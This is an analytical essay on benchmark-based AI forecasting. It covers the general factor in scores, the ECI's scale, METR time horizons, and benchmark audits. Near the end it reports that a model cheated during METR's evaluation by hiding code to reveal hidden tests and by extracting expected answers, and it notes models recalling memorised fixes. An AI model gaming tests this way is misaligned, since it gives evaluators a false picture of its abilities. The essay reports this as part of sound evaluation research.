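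Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since developers introduced reasoning models. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. The last figure comes from only four models. With so few models and tests, the first component of random numbers explains about 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% is not evidence for or against a weaker general factor. Krakauer calls the later structure unconfirmed.

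Krakauer also removed the first component from five tests and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, which he reads as a sign of specialisation under the general factor. Most of this pattern is a mathematical result of removing the component. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so each model's remaining scores had to add up to about zero. Five columns that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive correlations that remained between competition mathematics and difficult science questions, and between school-level word problems and short programming tasks, are more interesting.

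Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* provides the best evidence for a second dimension among leading models. The first component explained about half the variance in the data behind the ECI, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. It had high weights on tests of operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This matches the finding that Claude models score lower on OTIS Mock AIME than other models with the same ECI, though the two findings use overlapping data.

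### Why the scores might move together

A general factor is a pattern in the scores that several different causes could produce. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that take separate work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. The correlations between benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

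The difference matters a lot to a forecaster, because abilities that no test measures should improve along with the rest in the deep world, but in the contingent world they improve only if developers work on them.

Both possibilities have precedents. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, while early language models were trained only to predict web text and still beat specialised systems on a range of language tasks. The second component slightly favours the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding by AI agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. This evidence is weak, as Epoch AI says, because a single strong ability could coexist with a few specialised ones.

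#### Computing power and data

Training larger models on more data may improve many abilities at once, even if those abilities have nothing else in common. Ruan and colleagues found that, within families of models built by the same recipe, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of one reasoning benchmark, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjustment for each model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). By this measure, size explains only part of the agreement. But the number of parameters does not reflect how much data a model was trained on, so some of the remaining correlation may come from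 training compute. A better test would compare models with the same training compute. If their rankings were still similar across tests, compute could not be the whole explanation.

Compute may raise benchmark scores by increasing a common ability, but it could also raise them without one. Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence since 1916, when Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Krakauer calls this sampling theory. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test depends equally on 60 of them chosen at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, which gives a correlation of about 0.6 without any general ability. A rival theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities help one another to develop.

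#### Developers working on everything

If developers improve many things separately but at the same time, scores should agree less once the general upward trend is removed. Krakauer subtracted the trend by release date from each of five tests, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining agreement could reflect a common ability, or it could reflect differences in resources, since a developer with more money or staff than its rivals can be ahead on every test at any given date.

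Comparisons between training methods are more informative. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on language modelling (−0.50). These opposite correlations are hard to explain if developers can only raise or lower a single ability. But the models came from different companies and differed in more than instruction training.

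A developer could separate the explanations better by training identical copies of one model on different kinds of task, then giving every copy the same wide range of tests. Training on legal documents would also help somewhat with geometry in the deep world, but would help mainly with legal documents in the contingent world. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment on leading models because they see only the finished product.

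#### Similar tests

Benchmark scores may also agree because test designers chose similar tasks. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their 12 tests did not cover spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, which probably strengthened their general factor. Some of their tests were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.97 between European and US history and up to 0.99 between groups of knowledge questions. Still, similarity does not seem to explain all of the agreement. The average correlation across the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 between the verbal parts of a well-known human intelligence test, which are also similar to one another. Part of that gap may come from the length of the AI tests, since longer tests have less random error. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

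Tests of history, programming and chemistry may look diverse but still share a format that suits language models, with a clear written question and a checkable answer. This similarity is more worrying than an overlap in subjects, and harder to find by comparing subjects. *General capability*, a forum essay, describes benchmarks as "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that what models can do influences which benchmarks people make. Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 between categories shows that scores correlate across subjects, but not that they would correlate with scores on tests in other formats.

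Epoch AI suggests checking this by finding an unusual benchmark whose contents have not leaked into training data and seeing whether it correlates with the general component. But outsiders don't know what developers used for training, so they cannot tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model. Also, benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, so the well-known unusual ones may be unrepresentative. Researchers could reduce the second problem by listing a range of abilities in advance, testing a random selection, and publishing the results whatever they are.

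These explanations are compatible, and the evidence suggests a mixture of them. Scale explains a good part of the agreement between benchmarks, and similarity between tests explains some of it. The rest could come from a common ability or from developers working to improve many abilities at once, and the two are hard to tell apart with existing data.

### What a general factor supports

The general factor is strong enough to justify ranking models by one number and estimating a missing score on a test similar to the others. But these estimates are imprecise even when the factor explains most of the variance in a test's scores. If it explains 75%, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is half that of the scores. On a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a typical error is about 10 points. If the factor explains half the variance, as in Epoch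 AI's analysis, the typical error is about 14 points.

Estimates are worst for models that differ from the usual pattern. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. A forecaster who relies on the combined scores of general-purpose models could therefore overestimate how long it will take until some AI system can do a particular task.

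The factor also describes differences between past models, and a high share of variance is weak evidence that the newest ones still fit. When Krakauer added models to the four-test data in order of release, the first component's share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Old, weak models make up much of such a sample, and the gap between their scores and those of recent models keeps the share high even if recent models have begun to specialise. Comparing only models from the last year would reveal a change sooner, but it requires far more than four models.

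The strength of the factor gives no direct evidence about abilities the suite doesn't test. A forecaster who expects such an ability to improve with the combined score needs a separate reason, such as an experiment in which training on tested tasks improved it, or signs that developers are working on it.

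## Whether the scale has a meaningful unit

A general factor supports ranking models by a single score, but a trend line also depends on the distances between scores. When Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year and a forecaster extends that line to 2028, both assume that a one-point gain is the same amount of improvement near 130 as near 170.

### Order and distance

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place may be a tenth of a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, because warming from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase in temperature as warming from 70 to 80.

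Suppose there are five models, each a year newer than the last, and three scales for their ability:

| Model | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 120 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 | 130 | 8 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 140 | 16 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 150 | 32 | 96.9 |

All three scales put the models in the same order. On scale A they improve by 10 points every year, while on scale B the gain doubles each year and on scale C it halves. Someone who knows only the order cannot tell which scale describes AI progress. The choice of scale also affects forecasts. If we assume the last year's gain will repeat, the sixth model will score 160 on scale A. The same assumption on scale B gives a score of 48, which is equivalent to 156 on scale A.

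Real measures differ in the same way. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their ability estimates to METR's time horizon, and on that line a gain of ten ECI points corresponds to a time horizon nearly five times as long. The same models therefore follow a nearly straight line on a chart of ECI scores and a steepening curve on a chart of time horizons.

Percentage points on a single benchmark aren't necessarily equal steps in ability either. FrontierMath originally had 300 problems, so a model that gained 20 percentage points had solved 60 more of them. It might have become better at mathematics in general, or it might have learned one technique that 60 similar problems required. The number of points an improvement adds depends on how many problems of each kind the designers chose to include.

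The value of a point also depends on what the system is used for. An autopilot that gives the right control input only 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. But an AI system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would be extremely valuable.

Combining benchmarks would reduce these distortions if the distortions were unrelated, because some tests would stretch the part of the scale that others compressed. Critics doubt that they are, because test makers all want to separate the current best models from the next ones and have similar ideas about what is hard. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may therefore amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence. These critics still use benchmarks to rank models and to record when a model first manages a task, but they object to calculating rates of progress from the scores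 and to claims that AI is halfway to some goal.

### What the logistic formula fixes

Defenders of the ECI can reply that it does more than rank models. Its formula leaves only the zero and the size of a point undetermined, and changing either does not affect the ratio between two gains. For example, GPT-5 is 24 points above the original GPT-4, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5. Those two gains would still be equal if Epoch AI chose different anchors, just as two equal rises in temperature are equal in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A linear trend would also remain linear.

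This reply depends on the logistic curve. Take any function $g$ that preserves order, and replace every ability $C_m$ with $C'_m = g(C_m)$ and every difficulty $D_b$ with $D'_b = g(D_b)$. The expected score is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b \left(g^{-1}(C'_m) - g^{-1}(D'_b)\right)}}$$

This gives the same expected scores, so the new abilities can't be distinguished from the old ones using benchmark results. But unless $g$ only shifts and stretches the scale, the scores no longer follow a logistic curve in the difference between the new ability and the new difficulty. The ECI's distances therefore come from the assumption that benchmark curves differ only in position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the data would determine little more than the order of the models.

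Suppose four successive models score 27%, 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. If scores follow a logistic curve, ability rises by about 1, 2 and 2 units, so progress held steady at the last step. If scores instead rise in a straight line with ability, the gains are 23, 38 and 10 percentage points, so progress slowed sharply at the last step. Both curves fit Ho and colleagues' data about equally well, so the fit doesn't show which is right.

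The real index is less sensitive than this, because harder benchmarks still separate models whose scores on easier ones have levelled off. But the models that link an easy benchmark to a hard one often score near the top of the first and the bottom of the second, where the two curves differ most. With a slope of 0.2, if a model scores 70% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one, the benchmarks are about 8 points apart on either curve. If it scores 95% and 5%, they are 29 points apart on the logistic curve and 18 on a straight line that is equally steep in the middle. The scale therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve where benchmarks barely overlap.

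Education researchers have the same difficulty when they link tests for different school years into a single scale. Children's progress seems to speed up or slow down with age depending on the linking method, and there is little evidence for which method is right.

An extra point on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks, because their slopes differ. Ten extra points multiply the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. A stricter model would give the unit a clear meaning by using the same slope for every benchmark. One more point of ability would then multiply the odds by the same factor on all of them, much as a given gap in chess ratings always implies the same odds of winning.

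Even with equal slopes, the unit would measure success at answering the questions, which may not be proportional to the skill needed to answer them. For example, the best chess programs never lose to people, so their odds of winning are practically infinite, but few players would call them infinitely better at chess.

### The straight line and the 2024 acceleration

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 of their units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. This is some evidence that the scale has a meaningful unit, because the method uses no dates and an arbitrarily distorted scale would be unlikely to produce a straight line.

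The steady rise in ECI scores might partly reflect how benchmarks are made. Researchers build new benchmarks for current models and the ones they expect next. If each generation of tests is harder than the last by a similar amount relative to the range it covers, measured ability will rise steadily for as long as models keep mastering one generation after another. The trend would still be useful for predicting the next ECI score.

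Epoch AI claims that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. To test this, its researchers took the 17 models that had set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. They fitted two connected straight lines to those models' scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024.

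Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, so Epoch AI compared them on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The odds in favour of the bent line were about 13 to 1 on the first measure and about 6 to 1 on the second. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 17 points, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on the first measure and 80% on the second. The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier speed.

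The date of the acceleration is also uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That interval ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, which seems to count against crediting them with the acceleration. The method probably explains the mismatch, because the two segments have to meet and so can represent a sudden jump in September only as a bend some months earlier.

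In a later analysis that also allowed for a jump, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, the best predictions came from using separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

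Noisy estimates can also easily make a trend appear to bend when the rate of progress is constant. Ho and colleagues simulated models that improved at a constant rate and ran their acceleration detector on the results. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% with some combinations of noise and observation period. On the real data, the detector found a speed-up of 1.95 times in April 2024, just short of the twofold increase it was set to flag. It was a cruder test than Epoch AI's later ones.

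#### How much depends on the scale

All these tests treat a one-point gain on the ECI as the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. The trend line steepened at a score of about 127. If a point above that level represented about half as much improvement as a point below it, the best models would have improved at a nearly constant rate throughout.

The scale might be stretched there because many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Adding them gives those skills more weight in the index, so the same overall improvement raises the score by more points. Critics of the scale point out that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, as one would expect from this change in weight. But the slopes would also be steeper if the tasks within each new test were more similar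 in difficulty.

In Epoch AI's table, the best score among models that do not reason before answering rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. A stretched scale would produce this pattern, because these models entered the same part of the scale as reasoning models. Better training of all kinds of models would also produce it, and GPT-4's early score is uncertain by about five points either way.

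Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% from October 2024, which seems to confirm the acceleration independently. But this speed-up, too, could come from the mix of tasks. About a quarter of METR's tasks are single steps that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer. A long task may require many steps in a row, so a small gain in reliability at each step greatly improves the chance of finishing. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten in a row 35% of the time, and at 95% it completes them 60% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks, which happened at about the time of the apparent acceleration.

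Developers changed their methods in 2024, and this probably had some effect. The evidence supports a real speed-up on the kinds of task that the new methods targeted. But "90% faster" describes growth in ECI points, so it doesn't show that AI ability in general is now growing at nearly twice its former rate.

### Human time as a unit

Time seems to provide the meaningful unit that the ECI lacks, because it has a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one. A commenter on Epoch AI's introduction of the ECI still preferred the index. The commenter argued that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because the ECI draws on more varied data.

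Treating minutes of time horizon as equal units of ability has strange results. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at 719. The 426-minute increase would then be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which comes to 293 minutes.

Forecasters usually avoid this by counting doublings, and by that measure Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings ahead. But the unit is then the doubling rather than the hour, and measuring time doesn't show that going from one minute to two is as large an improvement as going from eight hours to sixteen.

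The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to be timed on tasks from METR's codebase. If METR had timed people who were ten times as fast at everything, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same. If those people were faster by a larger factor on longer tasks, the doubling time would be longer.

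#### Scholl's objection

In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Scholl objects that difficulty is not a single quantity measurable in hours. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, persuading a head of state to end a war and discovering the laws of electromagnetism are also hard in different ways, and Scholl doubts that time is a common unit for them. He adds that nobody would use the length of their time horizons to explain what set Isaac Newton or James Watt apart.

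The commenters replied that METR's trend is an empirical regularity, like the fall in training loss, and that AI need not vary as people do. Scholl accepted that a measure that does not describe people could in principle work for AI, but said that people are a sensible check because they are still the main source of evidence about capable agents.

Both replies have some merit, but they defend the trend more than the unit. A regular trend in software tasks can help predict the next result on software tasks, whatever an hour means. Extending the forecast to scientific discovery requires assuming that an hour of software work and an hour of research are comparable. According to a commenter on Scholl's essay, METR's follow-up work in other fields suggests that horizons grow exponentially there too, but at different rates. That supports the general pattern, but also means that a horizon in one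 field cannot simply be converted into a horizon in another.

Another commenter suggested measuring a problem's difficulty by the length of the shortest hint that lets a fixed, fairly weak model solve it. This measure would not depend on human speed. But the shortest hint is hard to find, and its length would depend on how the weak model was trained.

### An alternative curve for the time horizon

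Even if one accepts minutes as the unit, the past data may fit more than one curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They used the 15 record-setting models in METR's data up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

They first fitted a single S-shaped curve to the horizons in minutes. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow down, was 6 June 2025. METR had put the inflection of such a curve far in the future.

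They then fitted a curve with two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot \text{base} \cdot (1 + \gamma_2 \cdot \text{reasoning})$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, "base" is a model's ability without reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that do not reason. Each part follows its own S-shaped curve over time, with an estimated inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning became the main source of growth, and the two together looked like one continuous exponential.

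The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part curve and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair. Their curves have more parameters, and they tested all the curves on the data used to fit them. METR also fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, while these errors are in minutes.

Measuring errors in minutes favors a curve that follows the newest models closely. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, so missing it by 10% adds about 260 to the total of squared errors. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so a curve that predicted zero for it would add only 29. Measuring errors in doublings gives the older models equal weight.

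Later results don't fit the single S-curve. That curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point in June 2025. The record-setting models nearest that date had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, so the curve should level off at around 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes in February 2026. METR had revised its tasks by then, and its estimates for the newest models have wide error bars, but neither seems enough to explain so large a gap.

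The two-part curve is harder to judge, because Ge and colleagues expected it to stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Opus 4.6's time horizon was far above both curves. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from 162 minutes in November 2025 gives only about 210 minutes for February. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis of METR's revised data, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing power and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly.

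After June 2026, the two-part curve allows the horizon to grow at most fourfold, because each part can at most double once it has passed its inflection. The best ECI score rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, which corresponds to a horizon about six times as long under Ho and colleagues' conversion. That conversion was fitted to models released in 2025 or earlier, so this is only a rough sign that the predicted plateau has not arrived.

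Ge and colleagues did not present their curve as a rigorous forecast, and their explanation of the past could still be right even though the dates were wrong. They prove that when several abilities each follow an S-curve and multiply together, with their inflections spread evenly over time, the product grows rapidly until the last inflection and then levels off. Until then, the record would look much like an exponential. Extending the exponential therefore assumes that another advance as large as reasoning will arrive before the gains from reasoning run out.

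## What tests leave out because it is hard to score

A combined score can include only the abilities that someone has turned into a test. Critics argue that these are a biased sample of what AI might need to do, because the abilities that are easiest to score are also the ones that developers can improve fastest. If the sample were random, leaving out other abilities would make forecasts less precise, but not systematically too early or too late.

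### Scholl's argument about scorable problems

Adam Scholl makes this objection in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. METR's time horizon is based on tasks such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, setting up a web server at a given address and turning GPT-2 into a chatbot. For each task, the designers could write down exactly what counts as success, and a program could check it. Many other problems are hard because nobody yet knows what a solution would look like.

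Scholl's next premise is that scorable problems tend to be easier. If people can state in advance exactly what a solution must do, the solution is usually only a few steps of reasoning from what they already know. He allows for exceptions, including famous open problems in mathematics, though he suspects they are famous partly because people can so rarely state a hard problem precisely.

The last premise is that when developers know what counts as success on a task, they can often train a model to do it well. Scholl presumes that this is why AI companies pay for better benchmarks. Tests therefore tend to measure the skills that current models are most likely to have, and high scores may overstate what the models can do on other tasks.

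The first premise is too strong if it covers every kind of test, because expert graders can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have specified in advance. But this grading is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks don't use it. The second premise has important exceptions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a typical problem in that benchmark takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The argument doesn't depend on the second premise, though, because even if scorable problems were as hard as the others, developers could still train on them more directly.

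Together, the three premises show at most that scores overstate what AI can do today. To object to a forecast, Scholl also needs a claim about dates. He sees little reason to think that progress on simple, well-defined tasks measures progress towards something like inventing a better machine-learning architecture. He compares forecasting from benchmark scores to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. He does expect simple skills to come first, so failures are more informative than successes. A model that can't operate a computer cursor probably can't improve itself either, but a model that can operate one might be a year or thirty years away from improving itself.

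### The benchmarks-plus-gaps method

Forecasters can account for what benchmarks leave out by adding time to their forecasts. The forecaster Eli Lifland proposed this in December 2024, in an online discussion of the best arguments for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. His benchmarks-plus-gaps method has five steps.

1. Choose an endpoint. Lifland chose AI that makes algorithms improve about five times as fast as they would without any AI newer than 2024. He argued that AI could do this by taking over nearly all research engineering (implementing and monitoring experiments), as long as it also chose experiments about as well as the median researcher at a leading AI company.
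2. Choose the most relevant benchmark. Lifland used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks that take people hours.
3. Forecast when models will saturate it. From the trend and the history of earlier benchmarks, he put the chance of saturation by the end of 2025 at roughly 50%.
4. List the gaps between saturating the benchmark and reaching the endpoint. Lifland named four: tasks that take people longer, tasks with worse feedback on how the work is going, tasks with large codebases, and the need for AI to become much cheaper or faster than people. He also wanted to allow for gaps that he had not thought of.
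5. Estimate how long it will take to close the gaps at the 2024 pace of progress, then adjust for expected changes in computing power and for help from AI along the way.

Lifland found it quite plausible that AI would reach the endpoint by the end of 2028, with AGI possibly following within a year or so.

Suppose models saturate the benchmark at the end of 2025 and the four gaps would take 12, 18, 6 and 12 months to close. If they close one after another, AI reaches the endpoint at the end of 2029. If developers work on all four at once, AI gets there in mid-2027, when the slowest gap closes. If AI makes the work 1.5 times as fast, the two dates become August 2028 and the end of 2026. The benchmark gives the starting date, but most of the disagreement about the final date comes from the estimates for the gaps.

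Lifland acknowledged that closing the gaps was the most important part of the argument and that he was very unsure about it. He had little data on how quickly earlier gaps had closed, and it would hardly contradict a forecast that the remaining ones will take much longer. But unlike simply extending a trend line, his method requires forecasters to write down what the benchmark omits, whether or not his dates prove right.

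### Hill-climbing and the pace of progress on gaps

One commenter replied that step 5 overestimates how quickly the remaining gaps will close, because it bases the estimate on recent progress on benchmarks. Developers practise hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a system to raise a measured score. This raises scores on the tests they use, and probably on similar tests. It may not help as much with abilities that are hard to measure, because developers get no quick, numerical feedback on those. Anything that people learn to measure well becomes a benchmark, so the remaining gaps are by definition in abilities that nobody measures well.

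Forecasts based on a combined score can be too early for abilities the tests leave out. Suppose the score rises by 14 points a year, 9 from general improvement and 5 from work aimed at the tested tasks. An untested ability that benefits only from general improvement, and needs the equivalent of 36 more points, would take four years to arrive. A forecaster who sees only the total would expect it in about two and a half. If targeted work added 10 points a year instead of 5, the forecaster would expect the ability in under two years, although it would still take four.

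There is some evidence that developers do this. In a comment on *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, someone speaking for Google DeepMind wrote, "We do hill climb on notable benchmarks", and thought some overfitting was likely. The commenter also said the company tried to keep test questions out of its training data. It is much less clear how much of the rise in scores comes from hill-climbing. One of the few clues is that progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that Epoch AI suspects developers had not targeted in training.

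The critic of Lifland's method also said from personal experience that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would have beaten them in a coding contest but couldn't do their programming job for even a day. Most people with the model's scores could have done the job. The critic couldn't say exactly what the model lacked, but suggested taste, initiative and the ability to see what matters in a messy situation. The example shows that a model can have high scores without abilities that usually accompany such scores in people. Much stronger models have come out since, so we can't infer from it which abilities are missing now.

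#### What defenders can answer

The objection that gaps are unmeasured by definition doesn't apply to all of Lifland's list. Researchers can measure the length of tasks, the size of codebases, and the cost and speed of AI. METR published its first time horizons only three months after he wrote the list. The objection applies best to work with poor feedback and to gaps that nobody has identified.

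Defenders also point out that people dissatisfied with existing benchmarks have built more realistic ones, and that models have improved on most of those too. Critics can reply that these new tests cover whatever was next easiest to score. Running a new test on old models can help separate the two explanations. Developers could not have optimized them for that test, so if scores rise steadily from one old model to the next, the ability was improving before anyone measured it that way. METR's record partly meets this condition, because it includes models going back to 2019, but developers may already have been training those models on similar software tasks.

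Developers may also be neglecting some gaps for good reasons. A company with more promising ideas than time to test them might first build AI that writes code quickly, then use that AI to help it work on research judgement. Slow progress on a gap today would then be a poor guide to how quickly the gap will close later, just as fast progress on benchmarks is.

#### METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks

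METR found that models did worse on tasks its researchers rated as messier, meaning less structured, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This is the best direct evidence for those who defend forecasting from benchmark scores.

If that pattern continues, a forecaster can correct for messiness by adding a fixed delay. Suppose a model's time horizon on messy tasks is always a quarter of its horizon on tidy ones. Models will then reach a given horizon on messy tasks two doublings later than on tidy ones, which is 14 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months. Hill-climbing would also be a smaller problem for forecasts, since it would affect the level of scores on tidy tasks but not how fast they grow.

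However, the comparison covers only a narrow range of messiness. All the tasks have precise instructions and automatic scoring, and one commenter on Scholl's essay objected that the suite has no very messy tasks. Scholl added that real problems often require new ideas, and he thought METR's ratings did not capture this. Similar trends on slightly messy and very tidy software tasks are weak evidence about work where nobody can specify success in advance.

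Trends that look similar could also hide an important difference. If horizons doubled every seven months on tidy tasks and every nine months on messy ones, the ratio between them would grow about fivefold over six years, which would be hard to miss, but by only about 70% over two years. METR had just seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 when it first extrapolated the trend, so it could easily have missed a recent divergence of that size.

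The current version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), notes that realistic tasks often involve other agents, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability. It cautions that tests like its own may not be enough to forecast real-world abilities. METR's researchers estimated when AI would reach a one-month horizon, varying the tasks, models and statistical choices, and got an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval leaves out possible changes in the trend and doubts about how well the tests represent real work, which together account for most of their uncertainty.

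### Faults in the tests themselves

Several audits in 2026 found that widely used benchmarks often failed to measure even the scorable tasks correctly.

#### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from open-source projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required a particular way of writing the fix or checked for features the description never mentioned.

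That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Faulty tests may have caused some of this apparent slowdown, which a forecaster could mistake for slower progress in AI.

Some models got past the faulty tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This shows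 that the models had seen test material in training, but not how much it raised their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. After auditing SWE-bench Pro, it later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 to be broken (27.4%), while human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

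In SWE-bench Pro, overly strict tests and incomplete instructions make some correct solutions fail, while tests that check too little let some unfinished solutions pass. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right that only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, it must also have passed other broken ones, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by reproducing a memorized answer.

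Careful human grading can avoid some of these faults. OpenAI cites GDPval as an example, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each answer as a whole. This protects the test against leaks and badly written automatic checks, but it takes a lot of work.

#### FrontierMath

Private questions can also be wrong. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Most of the flags seemed valid to Epoch AI. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

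*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from backlist, reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Wrong answer keys that penalised every model would produce this pattern. The stable ranking is reassuring for people who use the benchmark only to rank models, but less so for forecasters.

Suppose a third of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, so that correct answers to those questions count as failures. A model that should score 30% gets 20%, and one that should score 90% gets 60%. The models stay in the same order, but on the ECI's logistic curve with a slope of 0.2, the gap between them shrinks from 15 points of ability to 9. Epoch AI's program could partly compensate by estimating a lower slope for the benchmark. Even so, faulty keys could make progress look slower near the top, and anyone who compared scores from different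 versions of the benchmark could mistake a correction of the keys for a sudden advance.

#### Three time horizons for one model

Even when tasks are sound, researchers must decide what counts as success. METR (2026) had to make this decision when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

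METR normally counts detected cheating as failure. It also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At a doubling time of four months, that is about a year and a half of progress.

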